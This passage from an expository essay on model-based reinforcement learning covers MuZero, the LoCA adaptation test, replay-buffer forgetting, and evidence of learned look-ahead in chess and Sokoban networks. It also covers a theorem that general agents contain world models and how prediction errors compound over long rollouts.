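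This is a good defence of MuZero's design, but it implies that the inner test works mainly close to what the agent already does. The prior is also an indirect guide to where the model is accurate, because it gives a low probability both to actions that earlier searches rejected and to actions the agent has hardly explored. Dream-MPC's penalty for uncertain predictions is more direct, since it is at least meant to separate bad predicted outcomes from predictions the model has no good basis for. An agent can avoid a cliff because its model is uncertain there, without having predicted the fall.

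### Whether the model represents the world

MuZero's designers gave its latent states no meaning beyond their use in predicting rewards, values and policies, so one might doubt that the model represents a world at all. The model can leave out objects such as the lamp, and its search can continue through impossible Gomoku positions. He et al. speculate that much of MuZero's success may come from using the model as a more powerful way to compute values and policies, rather than from planning with it.

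Whether MuZero's learned model represents Go depends on what representation requires. Pesonen argues in the preprint *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* that the test is whether a model is adequate for a user's particular purpose, not whether it is accurate. Scientists, after all, use simplified and even false models to draw useful conclusions about real systems. The account covers mental models and model-based reinforcement learning in general, and it implies that MuZero's model represents Go for the purpose of choosing moves, whatever its latent states look like.

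That standard might seem too easy to meet, since even a pepper mill can represent the Lithuanian city of Kaunas in a rough map on a table, to use Pesonen's example. But nobody could learn anything new about Kaunas from the mill, and a useful model has to support conclusions that its user didn't already have. MuZero's model does this when it evaluates a new sequence of familiar moves. Pesonen thinks it would be surprising if a model could do so without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure. Guei and colleagues decoded accurate Go positions from latent states, which fits that expectation, although training with a decoder encouraged the states to keep such information.

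Experience can also show that MuZero's model is wrong. The model predicts the reward for an action, the agent takes the action, and training compares the prediction with the actual reward. This makes its predictions more like Popper's hypotheses than the rat's disgust at a smell is. But the model represents only the reward for an action and the value of continuing from there, and it does so reliably only for behavior close to what the agent usually does. In the maze, it could steer the agent away from the poorer exit even if nothing in the model corresponded to a corridor.

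## Whether model-based agents change course when a reward changes

A model is most useful if it helps an agent both choose the better exit and switch when that exit becomes the poorer one. The agent with a model did switch in the two-exit maze, but its model was exact and had only four entries. In a similar test of agents that learn their models with neural networks, MuZero adapted only partly, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly.

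### The LoCA test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, based their test on the experiments that neuroscientists use to detect model-based behaviour in people and rodents. They called it the Local Change Adaptation setup, or LoCA. It needs an environment with two end points that give a reward, T1 and T2, and a small area around T1 that the agent can enter but not leave. The agent goes through three phases:

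1. T1 gives 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent trains in the whole environment until it heads for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. T1 now gives only 1. The agent starts every episode inside the area around T1, so it experiences the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest.
3. The rewards stay at 1 and 2, and the agent can again start elsewhere.

The lower reward is the agent's only signal that anything has changed. An agent that plans ahead would combine this reward with what it learned in phase 1 and head for T2 from the start of phase 3. A model-free agent would have to go to T1 again, probably many times, before switching to T2.

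To measure the difference, van Seijen and colleagues paused training at regular intervals in phase 3 and placed the agent about halfway between T1 and T2. The *LoCA regret* is

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where *f*ᵢ is the share of episodes in test *i* in which the agent reached T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests are 1,000 steps apart and an agent fails the first two completely but passes all the others, its regret is 2,000. An ideal planner has a regret of 0.

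They first tried simple learners on a grid of 100 squares. One of these was *Sarsa(λ)*, a model-free method similar to Q-learning that passes rewards back over several steps at once. For comparison, they also trained each learner on the new rewards from scratch. The table gives the regret in thousands of steps:

| Learner | From scratch | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
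| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Model-based, recalculates every value at each step | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states to learn | 32.98 | 0 |
| Model-based, updates only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |

Sarsa(λ) learned the task from scratch slightly faster than the model-based learner with the enlarged set of states. After phases 1 and 2, however, the model-based learner chose correctly straight away and Sarsa(λ) did not. The test can therefore distinguish foresight from fast learning, which a comparison on a single task can't do.

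### MuZero in Mountain Car

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the car had to come almost to rest.

In its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). In the other reported settings, its regret was between 2,460 and 6,120. When trained from scratch, MuZero mostly learned more slowly than Sarsa(λ), so its advantage came from what it had learned in the first two phases. But its regret was still well above 0, even though the task has only two relevant quantities, the car's position and speed.

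Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference. The amount of random noise in the priors at the root of the search mattered more. MuZero did best with a noise weight of 20%, which made the search try actions beyond its usual ones. With a weight of 60% or more, it failed to learn the right policy.

PlaNet never learned to solve Mountain Car, so van Seijen and colleagues couldn't measure its regret. They suspect the task was too long for it, because the car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point.

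### Plans that never reach the new reward

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a regret above 0 is hard to interpret, because the agent sees the whole environment again in phase 3 and may recover quickly for reasons unrelated to its model. They therefore tested agents during phase 2, while training still kept them near T1. They called an agent adaptive if its average return came close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2.

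They began with three learners that keep their models in tables and revise one stored value at each step. In their grid, a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three did about equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2:

| The model predicts | Value revised at each step | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state's | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state's | No |
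| Two steps ahead | A random state's | No |

The two that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so they did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

This can happen in a longer maze to the learner that revises only the current state's value. Suppose the left corridor has three squares, and the agent can turn back in the first two. With a reward of 4 at the exit, the squares are worth 3.24, 3.6 and 4. In phase 2 the agent starts only in the last square, so that value falls to 1 and the others stay the same. The agent chooses its moves by looking one step ahead. In the middle square, going on is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going back is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so it goes back. In the first square, going on appears to be worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so it turns round again. If the values stay frozen, as they do during a test, it will never leave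 the corridor.

Wan and colleagues identify four *failure modes*, or reasons a model-based agent may fail to adapt. This one is planning with stored values that the agent updates only for the states it visits. They think it also partly explains MuZero's results. MuZero trains its value estimates on targets it calculated during earlier searches. In phase 2 it gets new targets only near T1, so the targets for the rest of the environment still reflect a reward of 4. A search that starts far from T1 stops before reaching it and relies on value estimates trained on these old targets. MuZero Reanalyze should have less of this problem because it recalculates the targets by repeating old searches.

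The learner with the two-step model fails because its model's predictions depend on its old policy. Suppose the two-exit maze has a door in front of the fork, where the agent can either go in or take a payment of 1 and leave. When the left exit gave 4, the agent always went in and turned left, so its two-step model learned that going in leads to the left corridor. Once the left exit gives only 1, the agent calculates that going in is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and it takes the payment. It should have gone in and turned right, which is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. An agent with the successor representation adapted in the simpler maze, but it could make the same mistake here because its stored expectations also depend on how it used to behave.

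van Seijen and colleagues had measured this effect on their grid. Models that looked further ahead learned a single task faster but adapted much worse:

| The model predicts | Regret from scratch (thousands) | LoCA regret (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two steps ahead | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five steps ahead | 34.51 | 34.77 |

With the five-step model, the learner gained nothing from the first two phases. Wan and colleagues say that LS-Sarsa(λ), an existing method, has this weakness. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero's dependence on its own past policy may also be a weakness.

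### Old data and forgotten data

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a task in which a simulated arm with two joints has to hold its tip on one of two targets. The agents saw only small images of the arm. To choose each action, PlaNet's planner tried 4,000 sequences of 50 actions in each of 25 rounds. This took 5 million simulated steps, about forty times as many as in its original settings. Neither agent adapted well in phase 2, even with the best settings the researchers found.

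The main problem here was the model, which both agents train on a *replay buffer* of their past experience. A large buffer still contains many memories of T1 giving 4 long after the reward has dropped, and these interfere with the new ones. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2, halfway between the old reward and the new one and still more than the 2 at T2. The problem persisted in phase 3, when Wan and colleagues let the agents train everywhere again with all their old data. Neither agent reached more than 80% of the best possible return with any settings.

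Emptying the buffer when the reward changes causes the opposite problem. DreamerV2's model then learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, which happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so training it only on new data can erase what it learned from the old. The table in a simple Dyna agent doesn't have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

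PlaNet and DreamerV2 suffer from interference when the replay buffer is large and from forgetting when it is small. A neural-network version of Dyna failed for the same reasons. In a small grid world, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that some large buffers briefly contained a good mixture of old and new data. Agents with these buffers came close to the best possible return, then got worse again as the old data dropped out.

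An agent can fail in this way while still planning. With a model that predicts 2.5 for T1 and 2 for T2, PlaNet still meets the first four conditions for a Popperian creature, but it heads for the wrong target. For foresight, an agent also needs its model to stay correct for places it hasn't visited recently, and its planning has to carry new information to every choice that information affects. Rats can also fail at this after long training.

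Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that LoCA is an analytical tool, not a benchmark, and that it tests only whether an agent can apply new information to parts of the environment it hasn't visited lately. It doesn't measure exploration or other kinds of adaptation. An agent that fails may still use its model to learn a fixed task from much less real experience, as PlaNet did.

### Forgetting only what is out of date

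Wan and colleagues got one agent, *adaptive linear Dyna*, to adapt by not using neural networks. It represents each state by a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. States that are far apart share few features, so learning about one barely affects the others. An earlier version of linear Dyna failed the test, apparently because it planned from artificial states with a single active feature. The new version plans from states the agent has visited. It came close to the best possible return in phase 2 of Mountain Car, even when random actions replaced the agent's choices half of the time.

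Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the replay buffer. When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest memory. Theirs uses *local forgetting*, which discards the oldest memory from the neighbourhood of the new one. Suppose a full buffer holds ten memories of each exit in the maze, and the agent then visits the left exit twenty times. An ordinary buffer would end up with twenty memories of the left exit and none of the right. With local forgetting, the buffer would hold ten up-to-date memories of the left exit and keep all ten of the right.

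The agent trains a separate network to decide which states are neighbours. During an early period of random exploration, this network learns to give similar vectors to states one action apart. With local forgetting, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural-network version of Dyna all came close to the best possible return in phase 2. In Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed only about 30,000 memories, whereas it failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million. However, these environments were easy to explore, and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that agents may also need better planning when the goal is further away.

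Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead used a separate part of the network to predict rewards in each region of the environment. When an agent receives a reward that doesn't match its prediction, it deletes its memories of that region and retrains only that region's part of the network. Versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with local forgetting, including when the rewards were noisy and the area around T1 became slippery.

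This method suits the test unusually well because the agents group states with similar rewards into regions, and LoCA changes the reward in exactly one of those regions. The agents always found three regions: T1, T2 and everything else. A change that affected parts of two regions would be a harder test.

### New levels and new tasks

In LoCA, an agent must adapt to one new reward in a familiar environment. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on game levels and robot tasks it had not been trained on.

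Anand and colleagues tested agents on new levels in Procgen, a set of 16 games that can generate unlimited levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero scored 0.50 on new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Q-learning agent with the same network design scored 0.36. Its score rose to 0.45 when it also learned a model but didn't plan with it, so much of MuZero's advantage may come from what a network learns by predicting. With an extra training target like EfficientZero's, MuZero reached 0.64.

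A new level looks different, but the same kinds of things earn rewards. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the reward itself changes from one task to the next. Anand and colleagues trained the agents on 10 or 45 tasks, then tested them on new ones, first without any practice and then after 10 million steps of it:

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
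| New tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| New tasks, with practice | 80.1% | 94.1% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| New tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| New tasks, with practice | 78.1% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks it hadn't practiced, but it still failed most of the time. After practice, it was clearly better only when it had first trained on 10 tasks. Both agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues describe as weak positive transfer.

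They suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. MuZero's experience came from the training tasks, so its model may have been inaccurate where the new tasks required different behaviour. The model may also leave out things that matter only for other tasks, like the lamp in the maze.

Another reason the paper gives is that the agents had to discover what each new task rewarded. This makes the test less informative about foresight, because without practice even a perfect planner with a perfect model would not know what to aim for. LoCA is fairer in this respect, because the agent has experienced the new reward before it has to choose.

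### DreamerV3 and changes in the robot's body

There appears to be no published LoCA test of DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or any later agent in the series. The results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 identify problems that a newer agent would have to avoid, but they don't show whether newer agents avoid them.

The closest recent evidence comes from experiments that changed the effects of DreamerV3's actions instead of its rewards. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength. After each change, one version of the agent kept all its old data and another kept only the latest 10,000 steps.

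| Change | Average return, all data | Average return, recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 467 |

These returns come from the later part of training, after the agents had 30,000 frames to adjust. The agent that kept all its data never recovered, so interference from old data still affects DreamerV3. But when Yang increased gravity by only half, the same agent recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded data reached only about 716. Much of the old experience was still correct, and discarding it did more harm than good. These results come from a single task, with three runs that started from the same trained agent.

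Old data can also become useful again. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that after a permanent loss of motor strength, DreamerV3 did better with recent data than with all its data (a return of 323 compared with 177). When the motors kept switching between full and reduced strength, it did better with all its data (481 compared with 290). A buffer that kept a more varied selection of past experience did well in both cases, with returns of 387 and 484.

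In these experiments, the agent encountered the change wherever it went and could relearn from each real step. To pass LoCA, it would have to choose correctly in places it hadn't visited since the change. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses DreamerV3 to help robots adapt to changes such as the move from a simulated car to a real one, but leaves changes in the reward to future research.

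## How much simulated trials contribute, and planning without an explicit model

Anand and colleagues' Q-learning agent did better on new game levels when it also learned a model, even though it never planned with that model. So even when an agent runs thousands of simulated trials, its success is weak evidence that the trials caused it. Researchers can measure what the trials contribute by switching off the search, either while the agent learns or when it acts. They have also found agents that have no separate model but whose networks seem to look ahead.

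### Switching off MuZero's search

MuZero uses its search to produce training targets for the policy network, to choose actions during training (which determines what experience the agent collects), and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these three uses on and off separately. An agent that wasn't searching followed its policy network.

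The eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changeable mazes called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where the agent used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
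| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and actions when tested | 100% |

The agent in the first row still looked one step ahead in its model to calculate training targets, which Hamrick and colleagues compare to having Q-values. Most of the improvement over this agent came from searching during training. Better targets helped more than better experience in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, but less in the other five tasks. Searching during testing usually added little, except in Acrobot and Go.

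The searches rarely had to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the tree without changing the number of simulations, performance changed little in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents learned reasonably well with trees two steps deep. Too many simulations during training made the policy worse in many tasks.

Trained agents also gained little from longer searches. With 625 simulations per action, they scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their usual level, possibly because model errors accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so the model wasn't the main limit. A breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of following the policy prior, performed very badly even in the true simulator. The cause there must be the value estimates, which seem to be unreliable for actions the agent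 rarely takes.

Hamrick and colleagues studied planning in new situations, where it should be most useful because the agent has no tested policy to fall back on. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on different ones. Searching in the learned model improved the agents' scores very slightly. Searching in the true simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

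Even a perfect model therefore can't make search work if the policy and values are wrong for the new maze. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and values do carry over, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model. They also suspect that many popular test tasks don't demand much planning, in which case their results understate what search can do on other tasks.

### Chess with and without search

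Search at the moment of choice matters far more in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. They measured playing strength with Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 corresponds to winning about 91% of the available game points.

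| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

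With 400 simulations per move, search made AlphaZero almost 700 Elo points stronger than its policy network alone, enough to score about 98% against it. That is half as many simulations as AlphaZero used for each move in training and a tiny fraction of what it used in its matches.

A better network can replace some of this search. Leela's value network alone came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, but adding search to Leela still gained another 440 points. Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that the network has never seen, and a single bad move there can lose the game.

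Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without any search of its own. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish rate every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and took about 24 years of computing time for a single copy of Stockfish. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the rating from the position and the move. To play, the program rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted rating.

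The program reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorizing positions can't explain this strength, because the program solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, even though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

It did have some help from Stockfish. The network gives nearly the same rating to a win in three moves and a win in five, so it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had ratings above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's ratings agreed, played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The network was still about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it.

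This program chooses among many candidate moves by score, but each score is a learned rating of the move, like the Q-learning agent's. It therefore appears to fail condition 2, which requires a score based on predicted consequences. Stockfish ran the simulated trials behind the ratings earlier. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The program could still meet condition 2 if its network had learned to look ahead internally.

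### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for internal look-ahead in Leela's policy network when it ran without tree search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. Each puzzle's best line had at least three moves, beginning with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A network that only recognized patterns on the current board would not particularly need information about the third move.

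Leela's network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the vector for one square from the changed version into the original run. If the network then rates the correct move much lower, that square's vector must have contained information the network used to choose that move.

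The square where the third move would land was unusually important. In one layer, replacing its vector had a large enough effect on average to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, to identify the third move's landing square. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

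These tests followed a single line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

Even when Leela's network finds the right move by looking ahead, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network favoured after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed the look-ahead working normally in these puzzles. However, the later layers favoured safer moves, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice.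 Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

Leela's value output could have prevented most of these mistakes. In 97% of the puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so an explicit one-step search using those values would have ranked the correct move above the chosen one. The network alone came close to meeting condition 2 in these puzzles but failed condition 3, because its look-ahead didn't determine its move.

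### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

Leela's network learned from the results of earlier searches, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating them. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent called DRC that learned to play Sokoban only from rewards, with no search to imitate. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC's network has a memory and, in the best version, repeats its computation three times before each action, but its designers gave it no model or planning procedure.

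After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of the test levels. I2A, an agent built to use simulated rollouts, solved 84%, and a large standard network solved 96%. DRC also learned faster, solving 80% after 20 million steps, when none of the other agents had passed 25%. It solved considerably more levels with extra time to compute before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones.

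A network might benefit from extra time for reasons other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined DRC's memory in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For every square on the board, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. The probes were much more accurate when given DRC's memory than when given the board alone, so the memory contained information about the agent's future actions.

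Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long route to the goal, and changed the agent's memory to favour the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

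| Change to the memory | Took the long route | Took it in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence that the routes guide the agent's behaviour, as condition 3 requires. The evidence that the network evaluates them by their consequences is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual levels in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the weights of a Sokoban agent, trained by model-free learning, to work out its planning algorithm in more detail.

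### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They show that an outsider could recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. An experimenter offers an agent two goals for the next ten pulls: the door opens at least *k* times, or fewer than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If it chooses the first goal for every *k* up to 7 and the second from 8 onward, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. The experimenter has learned this without pulling the lever. The proof uses such choices to estimate the probability of every transition in the environment.

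It makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes in a goal, which may consist of up to *n* subgoals in sequence. For each such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the recovered one, then

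$$\bigl|\hat P - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error can be up to 0.22 if the agent handles 11 subgoals and up to 0.07 if it handles 101, so the model has to improve as the agent masters longer goals. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error can be up to 0.015 with 101 subgoals, which is larger than the probability. A competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about a rare disaster. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no model.

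Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the assumptions. The researchers conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that an agent can do without internal representations because the world is its own best model.

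Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves that a policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It therefore doesn't show whether the agent runs simulated trials. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it, but an agent using the table would only look up entries.

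Another possible objection is that the theorem assumes a lot. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs good performance on only a small set of the goals, but the agent must still be able to accept different goals. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Q-learning agent in the maze, which can't do this, or to AlphaZero, which always tries to win. It also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, as most robots do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such cases, according to its title.

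### What "model-based" should mean

DRC is model-free in the usual sense, because its designers didn't build in a model and it learned directly from rewards. But Richens and colleagues would say that a sufficiently general agent of this kind has an implicit model. So researchers can agree on how such an agent works and still disagree about whether to call it model-based.

Hamrick and colleagues define planning as using a model to construct imagined trajectories. Guez and colleagues object that such definitions depend on an agent's mechanism and ignore the foresight it produces. They question whether a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly should be excluded. They prefer to judge an agent by whether it copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time.

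Bush and colleagues take a position between these views. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make the predictions in any way. "World model" is an even looser term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have used it for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together.

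The purely behavioural standard is too loose for the comparison with Popperian creatures, because an agent can cope with new situations by having good ratings, as Ruoss and colleagues' program does. Requiring explicit rollouts is too strict, because it would exclude DRC even if its network evaluates routes before the agent moves. The definition Bush and colleagues use is closest to the five conditions, which require the agent to predict consequences but don't require a separate model that produces them one step at a time.

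A separate model still has practical advantages. An engineer can run MuZero's dynamics function for longer, test its predictions or use it with a different search. DRC's predictions are mixed in with the rest of its network, so Bush and colleagues had to train probes before they could examine or change them.

### Skinnerian and Popperian machines

The distinction between model-free and model-based agents doesn't exactly match Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. DRC is model-free and learned from the rewards of real trials, as a Skinnerian creature does, but this training gave it something like an inner test. Dennett's account allows for this, since his Popperian creatures descend from Skinnerian ones. MuZero is model-based, but with its search switched off, it chooses actions without running simulated trials, using a policy it learned from earlier ones.

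The distinction is clearer for a single choice than for a whole machine. A choice is Popperian if predictions about where the candidate actions lead help to decide it. Leela's policy network may choose one move this way and the next from a preference for safe positions. Some machines are still clear cases. AlphaZero's choices are always Popperian because it uses search to make them, while those of the Q-learning agent in the maze never are.

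Researchers often can't settle the cases in between from behaviour alone. With an artificial network, they can change one of its predictions and check whether its choice changes. Bush and colleagues did this for DRC's routes, but their experiment doesn't show how the network would rate a route it had never considered.

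## What happens when the model is wrong

An agent that chooses actions based on its model's predictions can still choose badly, because the predictions may be wrong. Simulated trials spare it real failures only if the plans that would fail in the world also fail in the model.

If an error in the model leads the agent to take a bad action, the result exposes the error, provided the agent survives. An error that makes a good action look bad can go uncorrected because the agent may never try that action. Suppose the maze exits give rewards of 4 on the left and 2 on the right. If the model wrongly predicts 5 at the right exit, the agent goes right, receives 2 and corrects the model. If the model instead predicts 1 at the left exit, the agent also goes right, but it receives the 2 it expected. Nothing contradicts the model, so the agent can keep going right forever.

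### Blocked paths and shortcuts

Sutton tested Dyna on both kinds of mistake in 1990, using mazes that changed without warning. His three agents each took 10 simulated steps for every real one.

An agent can run into an error in its model and still fail to recover from it. In one maze, a short path to the goal was open for the first 1,000 steps, then a barrier closed it and a longer path opened. The agents' models still showed the short path as open, but real steps soon contradicted that. Two versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. Sutton's older system, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost no further reward.

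In the other maze, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path. Then a shortcut appeared, while the long path stayed open. Only one agent found the shortcut. The other two kept collecting rewards at the same rate as before, with no sign that they could do better.

The successful agent, Dyna-Q+, had an *exploration bonus* for actions it hadn't tried lately. Its target for an action was

$$r + \varepsilon\sqrt{n} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

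where *n* is the number of steps since the agent last really took that action in that state, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the bonus. The agent uses the same target in its simulated steps, so the bonus for a distant action can spread back to where the agent is now.

Suppose a maze agent always goes left, for a value of 3.6, and ε is 0.01. After 2,500 steps, each action on the right has a bonus of 0.5, so walking on in the right corridor is worth 2.5 and turning right is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75. By 10,000 steps the bonus would be 1, and turning right would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, more than the 3.6 for going left. The agent therefore goes right again at some point in between. If the right exit now gives 10, the agent will find out, but if it still gives 2, the agent gets only half of its usual return on that trip.

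In Sutton's experiment, the exploration bonus made Dyna-Q+ earn rewards slightly more slowly before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changes, it would eventually do worse than the same agent without the bonus. Sutton suggested that a further learning process could adjust ε to how changeable the environment is. The bonus also depends on a record of when the agent last tried each action in each state, which is little use to a robot whose camera almost never captures the same image twice.

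### How small errors grow

Even a model that is nearly right about each step can be badly wrong about a long rollout. Suppose a model predicts the position of a rolling ball, and every predicted step adds a new error of 1 millimetre in the same direction. What happens to the earlier errors depends on the surface. In a bowl they might shrink by a fifth at each step, because the ball ends up near the bottom wherever it started. On a dome they might grow by a fifth. If each step multiplies the existing error by *L*, the total after *k* steps is

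$$1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}$$

| Predicted steps | Errors shrink (L = 0.8) | Errors persist (L = 1) | Errors grow (L = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26 mm |
| 20 | 4.9 mm | 20 mm | 187 mm |

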